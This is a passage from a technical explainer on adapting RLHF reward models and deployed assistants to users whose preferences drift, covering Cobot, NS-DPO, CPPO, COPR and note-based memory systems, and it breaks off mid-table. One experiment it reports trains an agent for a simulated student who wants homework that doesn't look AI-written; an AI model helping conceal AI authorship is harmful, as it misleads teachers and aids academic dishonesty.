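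Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Most users gave very little feedback (218 gave it 20 times or fewer), and the learned policy stayed close to random for most users, except those with strong opinions. "User M", who gave feedback 594 times, loved roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M chose them 99% of the time. "User S" gave feedback only 69 times, but Cobot still learned to comment on the mood of the room 38% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice.

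Some users' preferences depended on context. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that User O especially disliked roll calls when Cobot kept repeating them. User P followed Cobot to its home room, which was usually empty, and seemed to want different things from it there than in public. Cobot could learn this because the current room was one of its inputs. Without that input, P's feedback would have looked inconsistent.

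Average reward, the usual measure of success in RL, fell as Cobot learned. Isbell and colleagues found that the total amount of feedback, counting rewards and punishments together, also fell, so punishments were not simply replacing rewards. They offer two explanations. Users' tastes change, and a feature that was exciting when new can become irritating. Also, once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish occasional mistakes. Users M and S gave less feedback over time, although Cobot had learned what they liked. Isbell and colleagues conclude that average reward is an inadequate, and perhaps inappropriate, measure in such a setting.

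Cobot's developers compared how M's rewards ranked the nine actions with how the learned policy ranked them, and found near-perfect agreement. This shows that Cobot learned what M had rewarded, but not that M still wanted it in October. M may have grown silent because of satisfaction, boredom with roll calls, or fatigue from training a program, and the record of rewards doesn't show which.

### When approval falls from 80% to 50%

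The tutor can face the same problem even when the student keeps giving ratings. Suppose the student approves 80% of the explanations they rate in September and 50% in March. A simple model is that an explanation is worth u to the student, who has a standard c and approves with probability

P(approve) = σ(u − c)

where σ is again the logistic function. The difference u − c was 1.39 in September and is 0 in March. Either explanations have become less valuable to the student or the student's standard has risen, and since the ratings depend only on the difference, no number of them will show which. In the first case the tutor should probably explain less. In the second it should carry on.

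Other causes can produce the same figures by changing which explanations the student receives or rates. For each cause, the table gives one way it could lower approval to 50% and a probe whose result would point to it.

| Cause | How approval reaches 50% | Probe and telling result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference drift | Explanations are worth less to the student | Offer an answer and an explanation side by side: the student picks the explanation less often than in September |
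| Hidden context | Half the days are now busy, with approval at 20% on those and 80% on the rest | Ask about deadlines, then compare free and busy days: approval differs sharply |
| Stricter scale | The standard c has risen for everything | Collect ratings of other kinds of help: they have fallen too, while side-by-side choices are unchanged |
| Fatigue with rating | The student presses buttons at random | Include something the student always disliked: its approval rises towards 50% |
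| Novelty wearing off | Explanations always deserved 50%, and being new added 30 points | Try a new format that is no better: approval jumps, then fades |
| Silence | The student still likes 80 in 100, but rates all 20 bad ones and only 20 of the good ones | Request ratings for a random sample: approval is 80% |
| Harder questions | Approval is still 90% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, but the share of easy ones has fallen from 80% to 20% | Repeat old questions: they still get 80% |
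| Policy-dependent feedback | The student approves explanations that are better than usual, which is now about half of them | Mostly give answers for a week: the next explanations win more approval |
| Preference influence | The tutor's many short answers have made the student impatient | Vary the share of answers at random from month to month: impatience follows the months with more answers |

For any two causes in the table, at least one of their probes distinguishes them. A side-by-side choice distinguishes drift from a stricter scale because the standard c applies to both options and cancels out. Novelty and policy-dependent feedback are easy to confuse because, after a week of plain answers, explanations could seem both fresh again and better than usual. A new format that is no better than the old one should impress the student only if novelty was the cause.

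Drift and preference influence are the hardest pair of causes to tell apart. The probe requires months in which the tutor varied its behaviour at random, but a student whom the tutor made impatient in October may still be impatient in November, even if the tutor has changed its behaviour by then. The probe may also cause the change it is meant to detect.

A tutor's student may have learned the answer to an old question since September and no longer need the explanation, so a new question of the same kind and difficulty is a better test than repeating the old one. Asking the student directly why their feedback has changed takes much less effort, and one question about deadlines may reveal the reason. But students don't always know why they have become harder to please.

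Probes also use up ratings. It takes about 20 ratings to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true approval rate of 80% from one of 50% at the 5% significance level, so nine probes would take at least 180. If the student has 100 exchanges a day and rates one in 20, as often as Cobot received feedback, collecting 180 ratings would take 36 days, during which the student may change again. The tutor should therefore start with likely causes that take few ratings to check.

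### How stable are people's ratings?

People often rate the same thing differently even when nothing relevant has changed, which makes the probes work less well. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of AI responses to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Guessing would give 50% or less, since they could also answer "about the same". By the same calculation as before, it takes about 30 repeats to distinguish 74% agreement from 50%, and about 260 to distinguish 59% from 50%.

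People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then repeated 24 pairs after a delay with the order reversed. People gave exactly the same rating for meaning on 19 of these pairs, for form on 18 and for overall similarity on 16. Both studies are small, and neither followed participants for months.

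A person's ratings can disagree even when no time has passed between them. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four language models side by side, then scored and ranked them. The model with the highest score was also ranked first in only 68.8% of trials. Behavioural signals, such as which model people spoke to first or how much they wrote to it, matched their explicit favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. If a tutor switched from measuring approval with buttons to measuring engagement, the student's preferences could seem to have changed even when they hadn't.

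The same study found that broad wishes last much longer. About two years earlier, the participants had described how they wanted AI to behave. Since then, 76% had started using language models more often, but 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. This probably overstates the stability, because agreeing with an old description is easier than writing a new one, and nearly half of the participants chose to edit theirs. Someone can also keep wanting clear, honest replies while the amount of detail they want changes from day to day. Still, when a student's ratings of particular replies swing within a few days, the evidence suggests that noise or context is a more likely cause than a change in the student's basic wishes.

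Collecting more ratings doesn't necessarily reveal why a user's feedback changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions spanning up to two weeks. They repeated six of the choices, shuffling the layout so that people would not recognise them. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on difficult choices.

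Some participants gradually based their decisions on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been getting tired or have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that reflect what matters to the person. Because the choices look the same in both cases, they call for data on people's reasons. They also trained a model on each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and decision rules were both unstable than for the most stable group. The participants were making moral choices rather than rating AI responses, but a tutor would face the same ambiguity.

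The best evidence on novelty comes from a month-long trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated it each time on 100-point scales. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap shrank partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more, so novelty wearing off explains only some of the change.

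Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the warm and cold versions throughout the month. Asking a tutor's users "Was that engaging?" would have revealed a shift that asking "Was that helpful?" would have missed. Participants also became sadder when conversations ended, especially with the warm versions, even as they found those versions less engaging, and one number per exchange can't represent both trends.

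Some ratings may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever stands out. They suggest repeating questions to detect missing opinions and rewording them to detect opinions formed on the spot. Neither check catches someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something other than what the designer intended. If a student who used to read "helpful" as "informative" starts to read it as "encouraging", the ratings will change and then become consistent again, and the designer should fix the question rather than the policy.

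Long-run data on individuals is largely missing. Cobot's User M gave feedback for five months, but mostly on whatever Cobot did next. *PRISM-X* measured people twice, about two years apart, but they did not rate their old responses again. The month-long trial reports average trends across many people, which can hide individuals moving in opposite directions. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) followed individuals, but only three of them, for three to four days. It found that some of their preferences settled by the second session while others kept varying with the task. There appears to be no public dataset in which one person rates the same AI responses repeatedly over many months, alongside a record of their deadlines, moods and reasons. Without such data, nobody can tell how often a fall like the one from 80% to 50% means that a user wants something different.

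## Learning a reward model from preferences that drift

If the probes show that the student really does value explanations less than in September, a tutor trained with RLHF has an outdated reward model, and the comparisons that shaped it are still in the training data. The tutor's developer has to decide how much weight to give those comparisons when training the next version.

### Scores with a date

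Standard RLHF fits its reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person chooses response a over response a′ to a prompt x is

P(a beats a′ | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. If explanations beat plain answers in 80% of comparisons, the gap in scores is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Adding 5 to both scores changes no probability, so comparisons determine only the gaps.

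These scores have no date, so the model can account for a change of mind only as noise. If the student picks explanations 80% of the time for six months and 20% of the time for the next six, the best fit is 50%, which describes someone who never cared either way. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, therefore use a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which the scores also depend on the time t of the comparison:

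P(a beats a′ | x, t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t))

This version can fit any history of choices because it lets scores jump freely from one comparison to the next. But last week's choices then can't help predict today's, so the developer has to add an assumption about how preferences change.

### Three ways to treat old comparisons

A sliding window gives the latest w comparisons equal weight and ignores the rest. Exponential down-weighting keeps every comparison but multiplies the weights of the old ones by a constant just below 1 whenever a new one arrives. Change detection gives all comparisons equal weight until recent ones seem to differ from earlier ones by more than chance, then discards the earlier ones and restarts from the recent ones.

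Suppose the tutor has 1,000 comparisons in which explanations won 80% of the time, then receives 100 more in which they won only 20% of the time. With equal weights, the estimate is 820/1,100, or 75%, so the tutor would keep explaining. With a discount of 0.99 per comparison, the new comparisons have a total weight of 63.4 and the old ones 36.6. The estimate is then 0.634 × 20% + 0.366 × 80% = 42%, which correctly ranks explanations below the alternative.

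Discounting makes the estimate noisier. It reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, from 1,100 to about 200. If the student hadn't changed at all, the standard error of the 80% estimate would be 2.8 percentage points instead of 1.2. Discounting by 0.99 amounts to using a constant step size of 0.01, so it has the same trade-off between noise and lag.

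A simple change detector could check the comparisons in blocks of 20 and restart the estimate if explanations win nine or fewer in a block. While the true rate is 80%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 comparisons is about 3%. If the rate falls to 20%, the first full block after the change would trigger a restart more than 99% of the time. The table shows the average estimate under each method, assuming that a new block starts just as the student changes.

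| Method | After 50 new comparisons | After 100 | After 200 | Effective sample after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 77% | 75% | 70% | 1,100 |
| Window of 200 | 65% | 50% | 20% | 200 |
| Discount of 0.99 | 56% | 42% | 28% | about 200 |
| Detection and restart | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100 |

The window and the discount have the same effective sample size, but the discount responds sooner and takes longer to forget the old preference completely. The restart is best here because the change is sudden and large. It does much worse when the preference changes gradually, since a block triggers the alarm only about 2% of the time when the true rate has fallen to 70%. It also discards 1,000 comparisons that may become relevant again when the deadline passes.

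Windows and discounts discard or down-weight comparisons by age, but old comparisons are not always outdated. If the student spends the next 1,000 comparisons on essays, a discount of 0.99 per comparison leaves each earlier comparison about algebra with less than 0.005% of its original weight, even if the student's wishes about algebra never changed. Counting age separately for each subject would avoid this, but someone would have to decide what counts as a subject.

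### Discounting inside the training loss

Son and colleagues add exponential down-weighting to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the policy itself as the source of the scores. For a policy π and a fixed reference model π_ref, the implicit score is

r(x, a) = τ log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) + a term that depends only on x

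where τ sets how strongly training penalises departures from the reference model. The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. With τ = 1, an 80% preference for explaining means that the trained model's odds of explaining instead of answering are four times the reference model's.

The loss of non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO, is

L(θ) = −Σᵢ ρ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ(hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the implicit score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one in comparison i, tᵢ is when the person made the comparison, and T is the current time. The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts old data, unlike γ, which discounts future rewards. As ρ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss.

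The drift assumption limits the total amount of change but not its timing. If θ*ₜ stands for the parameters of the best policy at time t, then

Σₜ ‖θ*ₜ₊₁ − θ*ₜ‖ ≤ B_T

for some known budget B_T. The student can use up the budget in one reversal or in many small steps. Son and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained policy's expected reward at time T falls short of the best policy's by at most

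R = Õ(d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4))

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. For a fixed budget, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, while the usual n^(−1/2) rate for unchanging preferences needs only four times as many. The bound shrinks only if the total change grows more slowly than √n. If a student keeps changing at a steady pace, B_T grows in proportion to n, and the guarantee gets worse as the data accumulate.

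The proof applies to policies that are linear in fixed features before normalisation, and it requires some comparisons at every time step, so it would not cover a student who stops rating over the summer. The recommended discount is ρ = 1 − √(B_T/(dT)). In a synthetic test with d = 8 parameters, T = 100 time steps and a total movement B_T of about 3.1, the formula gives about 0.94. Any ρ from 0.5 to 0.97 kept accuracy above 80%. A sliding window of the right length eventually did about as well but took more training steps, and windows that included comparisons from the period of change did worse.

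Son and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three datasets with simulated drift. They measured how often the implicit scores ranked a new pair of responses correctly.

- In one dataset, opinions moved gradually from those of survey respondents in the United States to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, while methods that ignored time scored around 55%. Adding the date to each prompt didn't meaningfully help ordinary DPO.
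- In another, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's preferences to another's. NS-DPO led by as much as 20% when the switch came late and most preferences flipped. It matched DPO when 70% or fewer flipped, and also when there was no drift.
- In the third, the labels moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10% when the shift was gradual.

The results show that discounting helps if the drift resembles the simulated drift. In the tests with a sudden shift towards safety, however, the researchers set ρ using the time of the change, which nobody would know for a real student. They also trained each model once on a finished dataset, leaving online learning to future work.

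### Should the old preference survive?

Other methods try to protect earlier preferences instead of discounting them. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, modify PPO so that each response x has two weights. A learning weight multiplies the usual PPO objective. A retention weight multiplies a penalty for changing how likely the model is to produce x:

(log P_new(x) − log P_old(x))²

The weights depend on how likely the response is and how much reward it gets.

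| Probability of the response | Reward | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Raised | Raised |
| High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |

Responses that are average on either measure keep weights of 1. The method thus preserves likely responses with high rewards and lets likely responses with low rewards change. It learns little from unlikely responses with low rewards.

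The test used real people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The model first learned from posts about relationships, then from posts on 28 other topics, such as books, travel and cooking, without access to the first set. A larger reward model gave the final summaries an average score of 3.21 with CPPO, 2.61 with PPO and 2.67 with PPO retrained on both sets. CPPO's score on relationship posts rose after it learned the other topics. People also rated CPPO's summaries of 100 posts higher than PPO's, at 4.73 compared with 4.37.

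Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, avoid RL altogether. For each new task, COPR calculates how an ideal policy would divide its probability among the responses that people have ranked. The ideal probability of response y is proportional to

π_old(y|x) · exp(advantage(y)/τ)

where the advantage rises with the response's rank. COPR trains the model to match these probabilities. It also stores 1% of the data from earlier tasks and penalises the model for moving away from the ideal probabilities it calculated for them at the time.

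One version of COPR averaged 0.863 on a sequence of question answering, summarising and writing positive film reviews, compared with 0.848 for DPO with the same 1% of old data. Its scores on earlier tasks rose by 0.006 on average, while DPO's fell by 0.026. A second version's scores on earlier tasks fell by 0.021 on average, so COPR's results depend on how it converts ranks into advantages. The scores came from preference models and a sentiment classifier rather than from people.

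In both studies, the old preferences still applied when the new ones arrived. Someone who now wants good summaries of travel posts still wants good summaries of relationship posts. But a student who used to want explanations and now only wants to pass has replaced one preference with another for the same questions, so preserving the old preference would be a mistake.

COPR's stored examples would work against a change in the student's preference. Suppose the model was equally likely to explain or answer before training, τ = 1, and the student preferred explaining. With two responses, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so the target probability of explaining is 73%. If the student now prefers answering, the new comparisons lower the target to 50%, but the stored examples keep pulling the model towards 73%.

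CPPO could do better, since a familiar explanation that now earns a low reward gets a high learning weight and a low retention weight. But this depends on the reward model having already learned the new preference. CPPO assumes that the old and new reward models roughly agree on old prompts, and its developers protected the reward model's parameters that mattered most for the first task. This limited the fall in the reward model's accuracy on relationship posts to 2.4 percentage points, compared with 4.7 without protection. If a new preference replaced an old one, the same protection would slow the correction.

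The developer therefore needs to know whether the student would still make the same choice today. One way to find out is to ask the student to repeat a sample of old comparisons, and to keep protecting only the kinds of comparison where the answers mostly stay the same. Because people's choices are noisy, this takes a few dozen repeats for each kind.

### When only the scale moves

If the student's standards have changed but their wishes haven't, old ratings can still be useful. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used real-time scores that 50 people gave to learners in three video games: bowling, treasure hunting and hide-and-seek. Each person scored a learner continuously for five or ten minutes per game. The same person sometimes gave very different scores to nearly identical pieces of play at least 100 steps apart. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration early on and later expect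 progress towards the goal, though lapses of attention could produce similar inconsistencies.

Their method compares scores only within windows of ten scores, which span about five seconds. The person's current standard cancels out, as it does in a side-by-side choice, provided it doesn't change within the window. Ten scores yield 45 pairs, and any pair whose scores differ by less than 5% of the full range counts as a tie. A Bradley–Terry reward model then learns from the pairs. The pairs aren't independent judgements, since they all come from the same ten scores.

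With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, learners trained this way outperformed those trained by GUIDE, an earlier method that predicts the raw scores. With feedback from all 50 people, the new method did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. A second version, in which the 50 people's reward models vote on each pair, did best throughout and beat expert-designed rewards in the two harder games. Voting doesn't help a tutor that has to learn what one particular student wants.

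A student who gives five ratings a day would supply only ten pairs a day even if the window were a whole day, and those pairs would often involve questions of different difficulty. The method also corrects only for changes in the scale. If the student starts to prefer answers, pairs from September and March contradict each other, and the reward model averages them. Ji and Chen use the reward model to continue training after the person has left, so they don't test whether it can adapt to someone whose feedback is still changing.

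### Adapting from a few examples

A reward model can also adapt without retraining through in-context learning, where its input includes a few of the person's recent choices. If the input always contains the latest 16 comparisons, it works as a sliding window of 16.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that choices alone are not enough to adapt a reward model to a new person. They prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can remain wrong about that person even after infinitely many examples, though the proof covers only one layer with a simplified form of attention. Ordinary logistic regression can recover the Bradley–Terry weights from enough varied choices, so the choices contain enough information and the limit comes from how this network processes them.

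Their remedy is to include response times, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In their model, evidence accumulates at a rate equal to the score gap u, plus random noise, until it reaches one of two boundaries. If z is +1 or −1 according to the choice and t is the time taken, then

u = ½ · E[z] / E[t]

For an 80% preference, E[z] is 0.6 and E[t] is 0.216, which gives u = 1.39, the same gap as before. A student with no preference would take 0.25 on average, so an 80% preference shortens decision time by only about 13%. An interruption or a long reply could easily hide that difference.

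In synthetic tests, using response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for kinds of people that the model had not seen in training, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for familiar kinds. On choices between foods from 42 real participants, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples from a new group of people, but only from 58.1% to 60.5% with four.

These results concern differences between people, not changes within one person. The theory also averages response times over many people with the same preferences, which isn't possible with a single student. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably.

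### Training on a reward that keeps moving

Because the policy learns from the reward model, their delays add up. In the example with 1,000 old comparisons, a discount of 0.99 needs 69 new ones before the reward starts to favour answers over explanations, and equal weighting needs 1,000. If the student has 100 exchanges a day and compares two replies once in every 20, that takes two weeks with the discount and 200 days without it. Any stale values still have to be updated after that.

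Refitting the reward model can also change its scores for reasons unrelated to the student. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a new reward model might score everything one point lower than the old one. GRPO is unaffected because the shift cancels within each group of replies. For an actor-critic learner, the shift would have the same effect as the student becoming stricter about everything, and until the critic adjusts, the actor may move away from good actions as well as bad ones. Subtracting each new model's average score on a fixed set of replies from all its scores would remove the shift.

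In the experiment on Reddit summaries, ordinary PPO became unstable on the second set of topics. After about 7,000 steps, its policy began to change abruptly, its value errors jumped and its reward stopped rising steadily. Adding a uniform retention penalty made training steadier but slower, while CPPO was fast and stable. The prompts and the reward model changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the instability came from the changing reward.

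Discounting old comparisons also makes exploration more important. Once a tutor stops explaining, the comparisons that include explanations lose weight, and few new ones replace them unless the tutor occasionally offers an explanation and an answer for the user to compare.

### What theory guarantees under limited change

Some guarantees exist on the dynamic regret of a policy that learns while its rewards change, meaning the total reward it loses relative to the best policy at each moment. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments*, study learning over many sessions of fixed length. The rewards can change between sessions in any way, even in response to what the learner has done, but the effects of actions stay the same.

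Their algorithm, POWER, shifts probability towards actions with higher estimated values. At scheduled intervals it resets the policy to choosing at random, while keeping what it has learned about the effects of actions. Let P_T be the total change in the best policy's action probabilities over T steps. Apart from factors for the size of the problem and logarithms, the regret is at most of order

√T + T^(2/3) · P_T^(1/3)

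when P_T is moderate. When P_T is close to 0, only the √T term remains. If P_T stays fixed while T grows eightfold, the second term grows fourfold, so the average loss per step halves. If a student alternates between free and busy periods forever, P_T grows in proportion to T and so does the bound. The guarantee then gives no reason to expect the average loss to shrink.

The theory doesn't clearly favour windows or restarts. Fei and colleagues report that earlier algorithms of both kinds achieved regret of order (l + 1)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) in an environment that changes l times. POWER needs P_T, or an upper bound on it, to schedule its restarts. An earlier algorithm that tunes itself without either has a weaker guarantee, with regret growing as T^(3/4).

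The omitted factors are large. With two states, two actions and ten-step sessions, the first term is about √(8,000T) before constants and logarithms. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner can't lose more than T in total, so the guarantee adds no information until at least 8,000 steps. It also assumes that the learner sees what every action would have earned in every state, whereas a student rates only the replies they see.

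## How current systems learn from their users

A developer also has to decide where the tutor should store what it learns from its student. The options are the model's weights, a written memory of notes that the system looks up later, and the context, which is the text the model is currently reading. Most products don't change the weights. According to Transformer, when the chatbot Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading text from a separate database.

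### Weights, notes and context

Suppose the student writes, "From now on, just give me the answer." The message is in the context, so it can affect the next reply. If it is saved in a note, it can also affect tomorrow's session. It changes the model's weights only if the developer turns it into training examples, runs an update and deploys the new version.

| | Weights | Written memory | Current context |
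|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Hours in the fastest live products | As soon as the system saves a note | Immediate |
| Reversal | Restore an older version, which also undoes everything learned since | Edit or delete the note | Start a new conversation |
| Privacy | One person's data are hard to find or remove, and a shared model may reveal them to others | The user can inspect the notes, but they hold personal facts in readable form | The text drops out when the conversation ends, unless the provider keeps a log |
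| Interference between users | Likely if users share weights | None if each user has separate notes | None |
| Feedback needed | Usually many examples | One clear statement | One statement or a few examples |

Context is the easiest to use, but it fills up. If each of the student's 100 daily exchanges takes 500 tokens, a day of tutoring produces 50,000. Transformer reports that several models can process one to two million tokens at once, which is enough for 20 to 40 days. A year of lessons would come to about 18 million, so the system has to select from the record or summarise it.

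Notes can also cause errors. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, early versions of ChatGPT's memory saved many irrelevant facts, and models used to bring up notes where they didn't belong. For example, a tutor with a note that a student loves football might put football into every algebra problem.

A developer could avoid interference through the weights by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train a separate adapter for each student. LoRA freezes the main model and trains only the adapter, a small set of extra weights that takes up about as much storage as a short phone video, according to Transformer. Each student's feedback would then change only that student's tutor, so students wouldn't benefit from one another's feedback.

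Weight updates also complicate testing. Transformer cites the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who warns that safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after deployment. New notes can also change a system's behaviour, but they leave the tested model unchanged.

### Feedback by button

The most direct way to change the weights is to let people press a button while the system acts. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) used this method in a game where two players collect matching sets of cards in a simulated 3D world. The leader, a person, typed instructions, and the system followed them by moving forward or backward, turning left or right, or stopping. The leader could press a positive or negative button at any time while the system moved.

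To match each press to an action, the program subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of the press to allow for human reaction time. It then added up the presses between one action and the next and kept only the sign of the total, so each action received +1, −1 or nothing. Only about 63% of actions received feedback this way. If an action had no feedback, the program could give it the reward of the next action that had one, up to eight actions later, which raised the share to 82%.

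Training treated every action as a contextual bandit problem, with γ = 0. The update for one action was

c · r · ∇log π(a|x, o)

where r is the reward, x the instruction, o what the system could see, and c a correction for old data. If the policy that played the game had chosen the action with probability 0.5 and the policy in training would choose it with probability 0.1, c is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Suhr and Artzi capped c at 1. The correction also keeps negative examples under control, since the gradient of log π would otherwise grow without limit as an action's probability approached 0.

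Suhr and Artzi first trained the system on recordings of 456 games between people. They then ran 11 rounds of games between people and the system, retraining the policy from scratch after each round on all the data collected so far. Across 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions the system carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Most of the gain came in the first six rounds. About a fifth of the total gain came from people learning to work with the system.

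A shorter experiment compared five versions over five rounds. Borrowed rewards made learning slightly faster at first, but the version without them caught up. Discarding negative feedback hurt accuracy more, leaving it at 76.8% by the fourth round, compared with 81.0% when negative feedback was kept. A version that started with about a quarter of the recorded instructions improved from 34.8% to 64.2%, though people rated only 2% of its first-round games positively.

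This is strong evidence that simple feedback from real people can keep improving a deployed system. However, the people were crowdworkers who all wanted the system to follow the instruction. One student making 100 requests a day would need about 15 months to supply as many instructions. The update also doesn't depend on a rating's age, so praise given in September for explanations would still push the policy towards explaining in March.

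### Feedback in the user's next message

Most people never press a feedback button, but they do react by rephrasing a request, complaining, or moving on to the next task. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained a model on these reactions alone.

Chen and colleagues had a person and a model play a game in which both saw ten tangrams, abstract shapes that one player might call a bat and another the letter w. The person had to get the model to select three to five of them within 20 turns. After each round of games, a copy of the original model, IDEFICS2-8B, read the conversations and labelled each of the player model's actions as positive or negative, or in some versions neutral, based on what the person wrote afterwards. The researchers expected this to work even with a model that was bad at the game, because annoyance is easier to recognise than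 a tangram. Human annotators checked a sample and found that more than 90% of the actions labelled positive had drawn a positive or neutral reaction.

The study compared six versions of the system, which differed in the labels they used and in how they learned from them. The best one imitated the actions labelled positive and ignored the rest. Over six rounds, its share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%, and its average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. The starting model, redeployed at the end, succeeded in only 33% of games, so the human players' practice explains little of the gain. The study took four weeks and 7,230 games.

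Negative feedback helped in the card game but not here, probably because there are many more possible actions here. Ruling out one of five moves is informative, but ten tangrams allow 1,024 different selections, and learning that one was wrong gives little information about which is right. A tutor has far more possible replies than that, so a thumbs-down without an explanation may teach it very little.

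Pairs of people succeeded in every game, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the model still falls short of them because it lacks long-term credit assignment. The label for an action can draw on anything the person said later in the game, but the learner never adds up the rewards that follow the action. This matters most in later turns, where a mistake may have begun much earlier.

That would support the case for value functions, but it is an intuition they did not test. They also had much less data from late turns. When progress stalled in rounds 4 and 5, a model given more trainable weights in a side experiment kept improving, so limited capacity may be part of the explanation. They had avoided value functions because estimating one takes a lot of data, which they didn't have.

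### Turning a correction into a target

A complaint often contains both a score and an instruction for next time, as in "You should have checked the file first." *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to use both to train the model behind OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a person's own computer. The system works in five steps.

1. The agent replies or uses a tool, and the user's next message or the tool's output comes back.
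2. A judge model reads both and votes several times on whether the action deserves +1, 0 or −1. The majority vote becomes the reward.
3. If the message contains a useful correction, the judge condenses it into a short hint.
4. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and has the same model score its old response again, token by token. Tokens that have become more likely get a positive advantage, and tokens that have become less likely a negative one.
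5. After every 16 samples, a training step adjusts the weights with both signals.

For example, if the hint raises the probability of a word from 10% to 40%, the difference in log-probability is ln 4 = 1.39. Wang and colleagues limit this difference to between −1 and 1, because a few extreme values could destabilise training. When there are several candidate hints, they choose the one that gives the most overlap between the model's most likely words with the hint and without it. In tests on a 32-billion-parameter model, this method took 12.5 sessions on average to reach the goal described below, compared with 16.1 when the hint was chosen at random.

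The reward part uses the loss from GRPO, so there is no critic. For a personal agent, each action gets credit only from the reaction that follows it. In a separate version for tasks with a definite outcome, every step also gets credit from the final result.

In the tests of personal agents, another language model played three users: a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Each session opened with a message that didn't mention the user's preference. The system reached the goal once its first reply had satisfied the preference in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took, with Mem0 and Cognee as examples of systems that store notes.

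| Method | One user per model | Three users sharing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Rewards only | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Hints only | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Mem0 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Cognee | 15.1 | 14.9 |

With one user, changing the weights was no faster than taking notes. For the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0, a note-taking system. Changing the weights was faster only when three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the users' goals are related, so progress on one helps with the others. The speedup may also come from three users filling each batch of 16 samples sooner.

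One user did homework, one graded it and one commented on it, so they never wanted opposite things from the same task. Two students who disagreed about explanations would be a harder test of shared weights. The users' preferences also stayed the same throughout the experiment, and a rule such as "at least 100 tokens" is much simpler than most things a student wants.

### Keeping preferences as notes

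*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) focuses on changing preferences. Its system, PAHF, keeps a separate set of short notes for each user instead of changing the model's weights. Before acting, it looks up relevant notes and asks the user a question if the request is still ambiguous. If the user corrects the action, a language model decides whether the correction is worth saving. If so, it rewrites the most similar note, or adds a new one if none is similar enough.

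The evaluation had four phases. The agent learned the preferences of simulated users, was tested without feedback, repeated the training tasks with users whose preferences had changed, and was tested again. In one set of tasks, a household robot fetched and put away objects for 40 users. In the other, a shopping assistant served 20 users and picked one of three products or none. The table shows the percentage of test tasks done correctly.

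| Feedback the agent could use | Household, before change | Household, after | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after |
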